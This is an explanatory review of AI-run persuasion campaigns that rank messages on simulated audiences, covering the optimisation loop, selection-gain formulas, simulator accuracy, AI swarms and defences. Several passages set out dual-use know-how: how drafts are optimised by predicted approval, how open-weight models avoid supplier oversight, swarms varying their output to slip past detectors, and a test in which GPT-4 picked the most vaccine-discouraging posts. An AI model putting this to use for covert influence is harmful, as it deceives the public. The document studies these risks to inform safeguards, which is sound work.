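# Automated persuasion campaigns that test messages on simulated audiences: evidence, detection and safeguards

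## What a simulation-based persuasion campaign is

An influence operation is an organised effort to shift what a public believes or discusses while hiding who is behind it. States, political parties and hired firms ran such operations long before language models existed. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines them as deceptive attempts to sway opinion or politics "without revealing the true identity or intentions of the actors behind them".

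In a simulation-based persuasion campaign, software writes many candidate messages, uses a language model to predict how people would respond to each, and selects or revises messages based on those predictions. The language model is the simulated audience, and it often runs as many copies, each with a different personal profile. A pharmacy chain could openly use this method to word its vaccination reminders, but the worry is its use in influence operations.

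The usual baseline for that worry is the Russian Internet Research Agency, which ran a covert operation on Twitter around the 2016 US election. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a *Science* article by 22 researchers, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) report that 1% of users saw 70% of the agency's content, with no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They don't attribute this only to technical limits, but they do point to the cost and slowness of manual work, which AI could remove. Whether cheaper and faster iteration would persuade more people has to be tested, and depends partly on how the process works.

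### The loop, step by step

The process has seven steps: profile the audience, write candidate messages, predict responses, select and revise, publish, measure the reaction, and feed the result back. Vaccination reminders are a harmless example. In November 2022, the American chain CVS Pharmacy texted patients reminders to get a COVID-19 booster. Milkman, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Megastudy shows that reminders boost vaccination but adding free rides does not*, randomly assigned 3.66 million patients to receive one of eight versions or no message. The trial used no simulated audience, but suppose a chain wanted to use one to plan next autumn's reminders.

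A health service would start with what it knows about its patients (age, region, whether they had last year's jab) and turn this into short descriptions for the model to base its answers on. An influence operation would scrape public posts instead. The Intercept's *Pentagon Document* (2025) describes a US Special Operations Command wish list that includes software to do this automatically. The software would also read the profiles of people who try to discredit the command's messages and target each of them with a message. More detailed profiles are not always better. In *What Matters for LLM Persona Simulation* (2026), a test on one Google Ads campaign, plain demographic labels worked better than fuller descriptions of imagined customers.

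Next the software writes candidate messages. *Improving Interpersonal Communication by Simulating Audiences with Language Models* (Liu, Yen and colleagues, 2023) describes an early, benign version of the procedure, meant for tasks like writing a dating profile. A language model lists pieces of advice for the situation, some deliberately unorthodox, and drafts three messages for each combination of advice. Four pieces of advice give fifteen combinations, so the chain could start with as many as 45 reminders. One might suggest a particular Tuesday appointment, another might quote the local infection rate, and a third might do both.

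In the prediction step, Liu and colleagues had the model answer as each audience member in turn and compare the drafts two at a time, because models are poor at telling closely matched drafts apart when they grade them one by one. The preferred draft in each pair gets one point, and a tie gives each draft half a point. The drafts are then ranked by total points, with more weight given to the audience members who matter most to the goal.

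The chain might then simply send the winning message. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) went further and retrained the model that wrote the messages. They showed pairs of sales pitches, election messages or social media posts to 20 simulated personas, then trained the model on the text most personas preferred, so that its later drafts resembled earlier winners. They tested one task, product descriptions, on real people, who chose the trained model's text over the untrained model's in 56.2% of 925 comparisons.

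People outside the campaign see messages only at the publishing step. CVS sent its texts under its own name, whereas a covert campaign publishes through accounts or adverts that conceal the sponsor. CVS could also measure its intended outcome, since its records show who got a booster within 30 days. A covert operator usually has only likes, replies and shares, which are weak evidence that anyone changed their mind. The campaign uses whatever it can measure to update the profiles, drafts and predictions for the next round. In an earlier version of their article, Schroeder and colleagues say that even self-optimising systems cannot improve without measurable feedback.

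### How much choosing can add

The treatment effect of a message is the difference it makes to an outcome, measured against people who did not see it. In the CVS trial, the eight effects ranged from 0.95 to 1.20 percentage points, with an average of 1.05. The best message, which proposed a day, time and place for the appointment, beat the average by roughly 0.15 points, a difference called the selection gain. Per 10,000 patients, an average reminder produced about 105 extra boosters and the best one about 120, so most of the benefit came from sending any reminder. The figure of 120 is probably a little high, because the top performer's score in a large test tends to be partly due to luck. Duckworth and Milkman (2022) call this the winner's curse in *A guide to megastudies*.

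A simulated audience can capture only some of this gain. If predicted scores and true effects are jointly normal, the expected selection gain is

$$G = \rho\,\sigma\,e_n$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true effects among the candidates, $\rho$ is the correlation between predicted scores and true effects, and $e_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. The last term is about 1.4 for 8 candidates and 3.2 for 1,000. Writing 125 times as many messages thus little more than doubles the gain, and with $\rho = 0$ there is no gain however many messages the software ranks.

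### Simulated audiences, live tests and simulated platforms

It is easy to confuse this kind of pre-testing with two other activities that go by similar names.

Messages are tested on a simulated audience before release, without any person seeing them. Public-health researchers openly propose this method, and *PHORECAST* (2025) presents it as a scalable, low-risk way to pre-test health messages, though not as a replacement for validation in the field. The test produces a prediction, which can be badly wrong. Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, found that models without data from the trial itself misjudged vaccination rates by up to 75 percentage points.

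Testing on real users happens after release. A company shows version A to some people and version B to others and counts what they do. The CVS trial was a test of this kind with eight versions, and the testing described in the *Science* article is mostly of this kind too. Daniel Thilo Schroeder, the article's first author, says in the University of British Columbia release *AI swarms could hijack democracy—without anyone noticing* (2026) that swarms of AI accounts "probe audiences with many variants, measure responses and amplify the winners", and the audiences he refers to are real people.

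To simulate a whole platform, researchers fill an artificial social network with software-run users and track how posts spread through it. *IO Factory* (2026) simulates entire influence campaigns this way. It logs which simulated civilians a post reaches and compares changes in their state with those in matched baseline runs. Researchers can use such a system to rehearse attacks and defences, but the findings depend on its built-in assumptions, and the paper's conclusion states that they "do not estimate real-world persuasion".

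The Special Operations Command document mixes two of these. It calls for "agent-based replicas of individuals and groups" on which planners could test campaigns, and for "comprehensive models of entire societies". The command hopes to buy the items on its list within five to seven years, so the document is evidence of demand, not of a working system.

### What language models make cheap

Most steps in a simulation-based persuasion campaign are older than language models. Campaigns have long used polls to profile the public and focus groups to try out drafts, and A/B tests are routine in online advertising. Language models have made it cheaper to write drafts and test them before release.

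Duckworth and Milkman describe a 2020 search for good flu-shot reminders for Walmart's pharmacies. In March, the organisers invited proposals from roughly 100 behavioural scientists. They received more than 30 designs and kept nine, which yielded 22 messages. Nearly 700,000 patients took part, and measurement ran until December. By contrast, a language model can draft 22 texts and predict how they would rank within minutes.

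A simulated audience may rank messages poorly, but people are also poor at predicting which messages will work. The Walmart texts raised vaccination by 2.0 percentage points on average, and *A 680,000-person megastudy of nudges to encourage vaccination in pharmacies* reports that neither experts nor laypeople foresaw which text would do best. The most effective one told patients a vaccine was "waiting for you". In the CVS trial, both groups expected an offer of free rides to the pharmacy to beat the other reminders, but the offer had no measurable added effect. A simulated audience that did only somewhat better than chance might therefore still be useful.

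Models have helped less with the other steps. A campaign still needs an advertising budget or accounts that people follow, although firms now sell such accounts. Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst, in *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, point to Doublespeed, a venture-funded company that advertises a way to "orchestrate actions on thousands of social accounts". Measuring a real change in behaviour also remains expensive. Duckworth and Milkman estimate that a large comparison of messages needs a sample of tens if not hundreds of thousands of people.

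### What makes a campaign illegitimate

A pharmacy and a propaganda unit can test messages with the same software. The propaganda unit's campaign differs in its hidden sponsorship, false identities and deception.

Vaccination campaigns also differ in whether they disclose their source. The CVS reminders named the pharmacy that sent them. One version was mildly staged to look as if it came from staff at the patient's usual branch, but the patient still knew which company was behind it and what it wanted. The Intercept describes a clandestine social media campaign, uncovered by Reuters in 2024, in which the US Defense Department called China's Sinovac vaccine fake. Readers could not tell that the posts came from a foreign military, so they had no reason to discount them.

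Neither the topic of a message nor the merit of its claim determines whether it is part of a manipulative campaign. OpenAI banned a cluster of accounts, probably from China, that generated comments blaming AI data centres for higher electricity bills. OpenAI calls the American debate about this legitimate, but objected to covert manipulation of it. In the Russian case, operators used ChatGPT to promote an "International Burke Institute", supposedly based in Israel, and instructed the model to remove linguistic clues that they were Russian. Some of the posts appeared to come from ordinary users with no connection to the institute.

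Deceptive content is harder to prevent than the use of a false name, because optimisation can produce it without anyone asking for it. El and Zou told their models to stay truthful, then trained them on the simulated audience's preferences. For one model, the share of election messages that an AI judge flagged as disinformation rose from 5.7% to 7.2%, and the share of social media posts flagged rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Harmful content increased in nine out of ten comparisons, though the other model's social media posts became more accurate. A sponsor who signs every message can therefore mislead people without intending to, if they select messages by predicted approval and never check the facts.

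Some cases are less clear. Schroeder and colleagues allow that AI tools with clear disclosure and no impersonation might help people who lack the time or language skills to take part in politics.

### AI swarms and synthetic consensus

The same loop that produces a message could also produce the accounts that spread it. Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep persistent identities and memory, and coordinate toward shared objectives while varying their tone and content. Under this definition, the agents also adapt to responses in real time, operate with minimal human oversight, and can deploy across platforms. Older campaigns also used coordinated inauthentic behaviour, in which accounts act together while misleading others about their identities or connections, but those accounts relied on repetition, manual scheduling and rigid scripts.

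A swarm could manufacture synthetic consensus, a false appearance of wide agreement produced by accounts that only seem independent. People judge what is normal partly by what others appear to think, and a hundred independent opinions are better evidence than one opinion posted a hundred times. According to the Max Planck Society's *AI “swarms” could quietly threaten democracy*, the illusion can influence beliefs even when people contest the individual claims. In the running example, the reminder would still be sound advice, but it would come from forty invented neighbours instead of a pharmacy. Over a week or so, each would mention having had their booster.

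Schroeder and colleagues list five capabilities, some parts of which they present as existing and others as things that swarms could or may do.

| Capability | What the authors treat as documented | What they project |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time coordination | Agent systems that combine language models with memory, planning and communication | One operator running thousands of personas; agent "societies" with norms of their own |
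| Infiltration of communities | Methods for mapping social networks and winning followers with tailored appeals | Swarms that position themselves for maximum impact and fit messages to each community's beliefs |
| Evasion of detectors | AI-written falsehoods that people rate as more human-like than human ones | Whole swarms varied enough to escape detectors that look for synchrony |
| Self-optimisation | No working example | Millions of small live tests, with the winning variants spread at machine speed |
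| Persistence | No working example | Agents that stay in a community for long periods and slowly change its language and identity |

Self-optimisation, the capability closest to a simulation-based campaign, is thus among the least documented. In the earlier version of the article, human operators still steer swarms in the near term, and according to UBC's release, "full-scale AI swarms remain theoretical". Marcus and his co-authors, two of whom led the *Science* article, are less cautious in their essay. They call swarms "now emerging" and cite leaked documents about the Chinese company GoLaxy, along with an AI-enhanced, Russia-linked bot farm of 968 X accounts that the US Department of Justice disrupted in July 2024. The bot farm is good evidence that operators already use AI to run fake American accounts in bulk, but not that those accounts adapt in real time with little supervision, as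 the definition requires.

### Where defences can interrupt the loop

Companies that supply models can act earliest, while campaigners are still writing messages, predicting their effects and revising them. They can refuse requests and ban customers. They can also apply a second-order guardrail, which restricts using a model to predict which harmful message would work best. Refusing to write harmful messages doesn't cover this use, because a simulated audience can rank messages without writing anything objectionable. But suppliers can control only their own models. OpenAI could ban the accounts that promoted the Burke Institute, but the articles on the institute's website came from elsewhere. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's supervision, so no supplier can refuse requests or ban users. El and Zou used such models to write their messages, and Batistoni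 and colleagues used them to simulate people.

Defences that examine content start working when it is published. Provenance is verifiable information about where content came from and how it was made. A watermark is a statistical or hidden signal in AI output that software can recognise later. Either may show that a machine wrote a post, but they don't distinguish a covert post from a pharmacy's openly signed reminder if the same model drafted both.

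Account-level defences also start at publication, and they directly target false identities and synthetic consensus. Investigators look for accounts whose behaviour is too closely related to be independent, or platforms ask for proof that a person is behind each account. The main drawback is false positives, where genuine people or human-written text are wrongly flagged as artificial or coordinated. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that real grassroots campaigns also come in sudden, coordinated bursts.

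Platforms can intervene at both ends of the loop. They can limit the scraping that feeds the profiles, and they decide how widely a post spreads, which adverts run and what data on reactions an operator gets back. Law works through all of these parties, by requiring sponsors to identify themselves or platforms to submit to audits. It has little effect on drafting, prediction and selection when an operator runs open-weight models on a private computer, because those steps then leave no trace that a supplier or platform could see. Outsiders can first notice the campaign when the operator publishes its messages.

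## How well simulated audiences predict real ones

A simulated audience helps a campaign only to the extent that it accurately predicts how real people will react. Language models predict the results of American survey experiments well enough to help choose between messages. They are much worse at predicting which people a given message will persuade, which is what personal targeting depends on.

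### What a query is worth in theory

Harris, Immorlica and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Persuasion Through Simulation*, study a simplified version of the problem. A sender wants a receiver to take some action, such as buying a product. Only the sender knows how good the product is, but the sender is unsure how sceptical the receiver is. The sender can first put a limited number of questions to an oracle that answers as the receiver would, which could represent a small trial on users or a machine-learning model. The sender then commits to a messaging policy, a rule for which message to send at each level of quality. The receiver knows the rule, updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule when the message arrives, and decides whether to act. Economists call this kind of game Bayesian persuasion.

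An example with invented numbers shows where a query's value comes from. Suppose a product has a 30% chance of being good. Half of all buyers will buy if they are at least 50% sure it is good, and the other half need to be 75% sure. The seller always recommends a good product and sometimes recommends a bad one, and buyers allow for this. If the seller recommends the product 60% of the time, the recommendation is right half the time (0.3 divided by 0.6), so only the first group buys and the seller makes a sale in 30% of cases. If the seller recommends it 40% of the time, the recommendation is right 75% of the time, so everyone who gets one buys and the seller makes a sale in 40% of cases. A seller who can't tell the two groups apart should therefore choose the stricter policy.

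If the seller can use the oracle to check whether a buyer would act on a recommendation that is right 60% of the time, it can tell easy-going buyers from sceptics. It can then use the looser policy on easy-going buyers and the stricter one on sceptics, which raises sales to 50%. The whole increase comes from the easy-going buyers, who now get three times as many recommendations of bad products.

The full model allows many degrees of scepticism, and each query splits the possible receivers at some threshold. A sender who chooses each query based on the last answer can keep dividing the remaining range, so $K$ queries separate up to $2^K$ groups. Ten queries can therefore separate 1,024 groups, while a sender who had to fix every query in advance would need 1,023 to learn as much. With four types of receiver and two queries, the best first query always divides them two and two, even if another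 query would help more on its own.

The oracle doesn't have to be perfect. Harris and colleagues suppose that, with probability $1-\gamma$, it simulates someone whose place in the population's ranking differs from the real receiver's by less than $\delta$. The sender can then secure an expected payoff of the order of $(1-\gamma)\,\text{OPT} - \delta$, where OPT is the payoff with a perfect oracle. Small errors therefore reduce the payoff only slightly, but if the simulator is often badly wrong, the guaranteed payoff is close to zero.

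Two assumptions limit how far this result applies to influence operations. First, the oracle has access to the receiver's actual type, whereas a language model can only infer it from a profile and its training data. Second, the receiver knows the sender's policy and so discounts each message correctly, which the audience of a covert campaign can't do. Planning also becomes harder if the sender can ask about arbitrary groups of receivers instead of thresholds, because finding the best set of questions is then NP-complete and no efficient general method is known.

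### From correlation to selection gain

Harris and colleagues consider a single receiver whose scepticism is unknown. More often, campaigners have many drafts for one audience and want to know which draft works best. The selection gain formula given earlier covers this case.

Let $T_i$ be the true treatment effect of draft $i$. Across all the drafts the software could write, these effects have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $z_i$ be the simulated audience's score for the draft, rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If scores and true effects are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$, the expected effect of a draft with a given score lies on a straight line:

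$$E[T_i \mid z_i] = \mu + \rho\,\sigma\,z_i$$

The campaign picks the draft with the highest score. With $n$ independent drafts, that score averages $e_n$, the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal draws. Substituting it into the line gives

$$G = E[T_{\text{chosen}}] - \mu = \rho\,\sigma\,e_n$$

The table below assumes that true effects have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The two correlations are illustrative.

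| Drafts | $e_n$ | Gain at correlation 0.33 | Gain at correlation 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.5 points | 0.9 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.8 points | 1.5 points |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.1 points | 2.0 points |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.3 points | 2.3 points |

Ranking 100 drafts with the more accurate simulator gave a better result than ranking 10,000 with the less accurate one, so the simulator's accuracy limits the result more than the number of drafts does.

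The derivation uses rescaled scores, so a simulator that doubles every effect leads to the same choice of draft as one that estimates the effects correctly. But the exaggerated estimates would mislead a campaign about whether the whole effort is worth its cost.

The assumed spread of 1 point is high for messages that resemble one another. The measured effects of the eight CVS reminders suggest a standard deviation of about 0.09 points. With a hundred drafts that similar and a correlation of 0.61, selection would add about 0.13 points, or 13 extra boosters per 10,000 patients. The formula also tends to overestimate the gain from very large searches. Drafts from one model are rarely independent, so 10,000 of them may contain far fewer distinct alternatives. The top-scoring draft of 10,000 is also the one most likely to have been ranked first because of some quirk of the simulator, so a correlation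 measured on ordinary messages may not hold for such extreme scores.

### An early pipeline, rated by people

The vaccination example was modelled on a 2023 procedure by Liu and colleagues for writing and ranking drafts. They also checked the procedure's choices against human judgement. They made up eight situations, including an airline's statement after a crash, haggling over a vase and a dating profile. GPT-4 wrote 30 messages for each and ranked them while playing the people concerned. Then 652 British participants rated the messages from 0 to 10 for how much they would help the speaker's goal, with 5 as neutral. They gave 12,180 ratings, about 20 per message.

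The messages that the pipeline chose scored 6.44 on average, compared with 5.50 for messages GPT-4 wrote when asked directly and 5.89 for those it wrote when asked to reason first. These averages count the haggling situation twice, the second time after the researchers had removed the advice to offer the seller social media promotion in return for a discount, which GPT-4 rated well but people did not. If each situation counts once, with that advice left in, the scores are 6.42, 5.60 and 5.88.

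Part of that lead could come from the drafting, since the pipeline wrote its messages from lists of advice. Comparing the chosen message with the average of the 30 drafts isolates the effect of selection. By this measure, choosing with the simulated audience added about 0.7 points on average across the eight situations. The gain was 1.9 points for the airline statement and 1.6 for a marital argument, but slightly negative for the vase, the dating profile and a white lie told on a date. The average gain was about 0.86 standard deviations of the ratings, while a perfect ranking of 30 drafts would be expected to give about 2.0. That implies a correlation of roughly 0.4 between the simulated audience's scores and the ratings.

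The failures are hard to foresee. When Liu and colleagues compared the drafts in pairs, GPT-4's preference matched the human ratings in 78% of pairs in a situation about sharing secrets, but in only 41% for the dating profile and 43% for the white lie, both below the 50% expected by chance. They could tell which situations GPT-4 predicted well only because they had asked people.

They also tried to predict which of two Reddit comments had received more upvotes, using 500 pairs in which one comment had at least three times as many as the other. GPT-4 was right 72% of the time when it played a typical reader of the forum, and 71% when it reasoned about the post without playing a role. The description of the audience mattered more than the role-play. On a cooking forum, telling GPT-4 that readers liked funny comments raised its accuracy from 60% to 70.5%, but on a strictly moderated social science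 forum the same instruction lowered it from 79.4% to 61.9%.

The procedure was cheap even in 2023. Each simulated audience member made 1,305 comparisons per situation, which took two to four hours and cost about $15. But the human ratings were also opinions about what a message would do, not measurements of whether anyone bought the vase.

### Seventy American experiments

Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues ran a much larger test, comparing predictions with measured treatment effects. For *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (*Nature*, July 2026), they built an archive of 70 survey experiments with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. All the experiments used nationally representative American samples, and the original researchers had registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to report only favorable results.

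The team gave GPT-4 a description of a hypothetical respondent, the text that participants in one arm of the experiment had read, and the survey question that followed. GPT-4 then predicted that respondent's answer. The team repeated this for other hypothetical respondents, chosen to represent the American population, and for the other arms of the experiment. For example, if simulated people who had read a message averaged 62 out of 100 on support for a policy and those who hadn't read it averaged 58, the predicted treatment effect was 4 points.

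The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human judges. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 working paper by the same team (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), reported a correlation of 0.85 for a slightly different set of 476 effects. Correlations stayed high for studies that had not been published or posted by GPT-4's training cutoff, which suggests that the model was not just recalling results from its training data. In the working paper, the correlation for unpublished studies was 0.90. Prominent open-weight models, which no supplier supervises, also did well.

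Putting 0.85 into the selection-gain formula would be a mistake, because the archive mixes experiments on different subjects. Across such a mixture, a model can achieve part of a high correlation by predicting which kinds of treatment move people more. A campaign, however, needs to rank messages that share a subject and a goal. Megastudies, which compare many treatments on the same outcome in one large trial, are closer to this task. In a second archive, of 15 megastudies with 606 effects, Ashokkumar and colleagues found correlations that were lower but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters. In the working paper, predictions were weaker for field megastudies, which record what people do, than for survey megastudies.

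Matching the experts is also limited evidence that a model predicts well, because forecasters failed to pick the best reminder in the Walmart and CVS trials. But a campaign can use a model to forecast how every draft will perform, quickly and at almost no cost.

GPT-4 was worse at predicting the size of effects. In a commentary on the *Nature* article, Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology (2026) notes that its estimates were around twice the real figures. He adds that combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts gave more accurate results than either alone. A well-staffed campaign could also combine the two.

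In its review of earlier work, *Simulating Public Opinion* describes a pipeline that drew on 319 published field experiments, mostly from economics, and asked GPT-4 to choose the outcome. GPT-4 was right about 78% of the time. This result is weaker evidence about message selection than the megastudies are, because picking the correct result from a set of options is usually easier than ranking a hundred similar drafts, and GPT-4 may have seen many of these studies in training.

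### The vaccine-post test

Ashokkumar and colleagues also examined whether someone could use these predictions to do harm. An earlier experiment had measured how different social media posts changed readers' intention to get a COVID-19 vaccine, and the researchers asked GPT-4 to predict which of those posts reduced that intention most.

Its predictions correlated with the measured effects at 0.49. The five posts it ranked most harmful had lowered vaccination intentions by 2.77 percentage points in the original experiment. If the formula's assumptions hold, a ranking with this correlation gains about half as much as a perfect ranking would.

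GPT-4 picked the posts using predictions rather than measured effects, so the winner's curse does not inflate the 2.77-point estimate. That estimate compares seeing one of the five posts with seeing no such post. The gain from selection would be smaller if an average post in the set also lowered intentions. The experiment measured what people said they intended to do shortly after reading, not whether they later skipped a vaccination.

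Even so, the test is an example of the use that second-order guardrails are meant to restrict, since GPT-4 didn't have to write any anti-vaccination material. Liu and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that their pipeline could improve phishing emails, and expected that training models to refuse malicious requests would help. But a health agency might ask for the same ranking to decide which false claims to rebut first.

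### When a good record is not enough

A simulator that did well on 70 past experiments may still fail on the next one. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, ask when simulated responses count as evidence about people. Many researchers adjust the prompt or retrain the model until its answers resemble human ones, then treat simulated and human answers as interchangeable. Hullman and colleagues accept this approach for exploratory work, such as deciding what to test, but it comes with no statistical guarantee for a new question.

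Their alternative is to collect some human data every time and use it to correct the simulation. In its simplest form, the estimated effect is

$$\hat{\tau} = \hat{\tau}_{\text{sim, large}} + \left(\hat{\tau}_{\text{human, small}} - \hat{\tau}_{\text{sim, small}}\right)$$

The first term comes from a large simulated sample. The bracket is the simulator's error, measured by comparing a small group of real people with simulated copies of them. If the simulator exaggerates effects by 3 points in the small group, the formula subtracts 3 points from the estimate from the large sample. A good simulator makes the result more precise and a poor one adds little, but neither biases it under the method's assumptions. In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, van Loon and Kanopka (2026) similarly judge that replacing people with models is unreliable and recommend using predictions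 to supplement human data.

This critique matters more for scientists than for propagandists. Scientists need to know whether an effect exists and how large it is, while someone choosing among drafts needs only a ranking that beats chance on average, and can tolerate many bad picks if each does the campaign little harm. Such a user should worry about systematic error, because it would push every choice in the same wrong direction.

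Simulated audiences have systematic faults. According to the researcher Jacy Anthis, who is optimistic about the method overall, models often give answers that are biased, sycophantic or less varied than people's, and they generalise poorly to new settings (Stanford University, 2025). Sycophancy is a particular problem for testing persuasion because a model that tends to agree with whatever it reads will rate almost any message as convincing. This might be one reason for the doubled effect sizes.

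Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Revising Context, Shifting Simulated Stance*, measured how easily a simulated person changes position. They collected 1,821 Reddit conversations about the AI models DeepSeek, Claude and Llama, and had a language model infer a particular user's view of the product discussed. They rewrote the last message from another participant and had the model infer the user's view again. On a scale where opposition is −1, neutrality 0 and support +1, adding arguments in the product's favour moved the simulated view by an average of 0.45. Replacing the message with a meme moved it by 0.49. A plain paraphrase moved it only about −0.04.

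Zhang and colleagues call the simulation robust overall, and reassuringly, rewording alone made little difference on average. The large shifts are harder to interpret. A good argument may well sway a reader, but it would be remarkable for one reply to move the average user almost halfway from opposition to neutrality, and the study did not check whether real users moved at all. The baseline accuracy of about 78% in recovering users' stances is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the correct answers were a language model's own readings of the users' hidden messages.

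Some of the difficulty may lie in how models revise beliefs. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) compares models' stated beliefs with those that Bayes' rule would produce from the same evidence. Large models' beliefs matched moderately well. For example, they changed more when the evidence was stronger and were partly insensitive to its order. Smaller models' beliefs were noisier. All the models deviated from Bayes' rule in predictable ways, even when the researchers told them to follow it. Large models could also imitate other patterns on request, such as motivated updating, in which people give more weight to conclusions they would like to be true. A simulated audience's behaviour therefore depends partly on its builder's theory of persuasion, and a campaign that picks the wrong theory will optimise its messages for an audience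 unlike the real one.

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) uses a Bayesian network instead of a language model to revise the simulated target's beliefs. The network is a set of linked beliefs with probabilities attached. For example, someone's view of a vaccine mandate might depend on how safe they think the vaccine is and how much they trust the health ministry. A language model breaks each message into separate claims, and the network treats each claim as evidence for or against particular beliefs and updates them. A language model then writes the target's reply.

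This simulated target outperformed ones that a language model played from a prompt alone. With a plain prompt, nothing separates what the character believes from what it says, so a polite concession can pass for a change of mind. The result is evidence against the simplest simulated audiences, which anyone can set up in an afternoon. It also indicates that some of the faults can be fixed, and a campaign with competent engineers could fix them the same way.

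### Personal targeting

Much of the alarm about AI persuasion concerns messages tailored to individuals. Tailoring requires a simulator that can predict which messages work better on a particular person than on others, and the evidence is weakest for this ability.

A simulator can predict a message's effect accurately within each demographic group without being able to predict how effects differ between groups. According to Bickley, GPT-4 predicted effects broadly well across demographic groups in the American archive. But if a message raises support by 4 points among both men and women, a simulator that predicts 4 points for each is accurate for both groups and still offers no help in deciding whom to send the message to. Hewitt and colleagues found in their working paper that when effects did differ between groups, GPT-4 predicted the differences poorly. There was a similar gap in a GPT-4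 replication of 154 psychology experiments, summarised in *The AI interviewer*. The replication recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where an effect depends on some other factor.

An extension of the selection-gain formula shows how much this matters. Split each draft's effect into a part that is the same for everyone, with standard deviation $\sigma_a$, and a part specific to one group, with standard deviation $\sigma_b$. If the simulator predicts the two parts independently, with correlations $\rho_a$ and $\rho_b$, the expected gain from choosing the best of $n$ drafts for each group is

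$$G = e_n\sqrt{\rho_a^2\sigma_a^2 + \rho_b^2\sigma_b^2}$$

Suppose a campaign chooses among 100 drafts. The part of a draft's effect that is common to all groups has a spread of 1 point, and the simulator's predictions of it have a correlation of 0.6 with the real values. The group-specific part has a spread of half a point and a correlation of 0.2. Choosing one message for everybody gains 1.50 points over the average draft, and choosing a separate message for each group gains 1.53. If the simulator predicted the group-specific part perfectly, targeting would gain 1.96. Its weak predictions of group differences therefore reduce the added benefit of targeting from 0.46 points to 0.03.

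Individuals are even harder to simulate. A digital twin is a language model set up to imitate one real person, usually from that person's earlier survey answers. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compares twins with the people they imitate across 19 preregistered studies covering 164 outcomes. The correlation between a twin's answers and the person's own averaged about 0.2, which means the twins explained about 4% of the variation between people. The twins stereotyped the people they imitated and were too similar to one another. They also seemed more rational and better informed than the humans, which fits the finding that large models follow Bayes' rule fairly closely unless told otherwise. In September 2026, Gupta (2026) reported in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* that digital twins do not yet replicate the views of the people they model.

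These comparisons mostly concern what a person thinks. A campaign would need to predict how a message changes what the person thinks. That estimate is the difference between two such predictions, so it carries the errors of both. The oracle in Harris and colleagues' model places nearly everyone close to their true position, and a twin of this quality is far too inaccurate for the theory to guarantee the sender much.

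Targeting can still be useful. An operator can send Spanish-language messages to Spanish speakers, or address farmers about fertiliser prices, without simulating anyone. Live testing can also show which groups respond, given enough traffic and a usable measure of success. The evidence counts against the narrower claim that a scraped profile and a language model are enough to find the words that will work on a particular person.

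### Audiences outside the United States

The best results come from text-based survey experiments on Americans, who write a great deal online in English, the language in which models perform best. Even in these experiments, accuracy was somewhat higher for white and Republican samples. Bickley expects larger gaps for emerging issues, fast-moving events, marginalised communities and populations that online data represent poorly.

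The little evidence from elsewhere supports this. In the test on published field experiments, GPT-4 did worse on studies in non-Western settings and on studies about gender. Liu and colleagues' raters were British, and the simulated audience failed on three of the eight situations. The large errors that Batistoni and colleagues found in predicted vaccination rates suggest that predictions of absolute levels may be unreliable in any country. None of these studies measures how well a model ranks political messages for, say, Moldovan or Taiwanese voters, which an operator targeting those countries would want to know.

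If the pattern holds, simulated audiences are most useful to campaigns aimed at Americans, including those run from abroad. A foreign operator who doesn't know the country well could use a model in place of local judgement. If the same operator targeted a smaller language community, the model would give worse advice, and the operator would have no easy way of noticing.

Retraining a model on real people's responses can narrow the gap between simulated and real audiences. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes open-weight models retrained on 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. On studies left out of the training data, the best retrained model's predictions were 36% closer to the distribution of people's answers than the original model's. The researchers could draw on a large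 public stock of experiments. For an audience that social scientists have rarely studied, an operator would first have to collect responses by paying for surveys or testing messages on the people it hopes to influence.

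## Experiments on whether AI changes people's minds

Using a simulated audience to pick the best draft adds to whatever effect an average draft would have. Researchers have measured the average draft's effect mostly in paid online experiments. In the largest of these, a text conversation with a language model moved people's stated attitudes by about 10 points on a 100-point scale, and recent models are more persuasive than expert humans. Covert campaigns mostly publish single messages, which have weaker effects, and AI-written messages are not consistently more persuasive than human-written ones. Tests on real platforms are few and hard to interpret.

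### Conversations

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, compared AI with expert human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic. Nobody told participants whether their partner was a person or a machine.

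To find skilled human persuaders, the researchers ran a four-round tournament among 1,154 crowd workers and invited roughly the best tenth. They also recruited 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, let them choose the issues, and paid them for about eight hours of research. Finally, they hired 19 canvassers from a fundraising firm, who had typically held around 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers. The best performers in these groups could win up to £1,000.

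| Persuader | Shift compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Ordinary crowd workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Crowd workers selected by tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI held to human length and speed | about 10 points |
| AI without limits | about 13 points |

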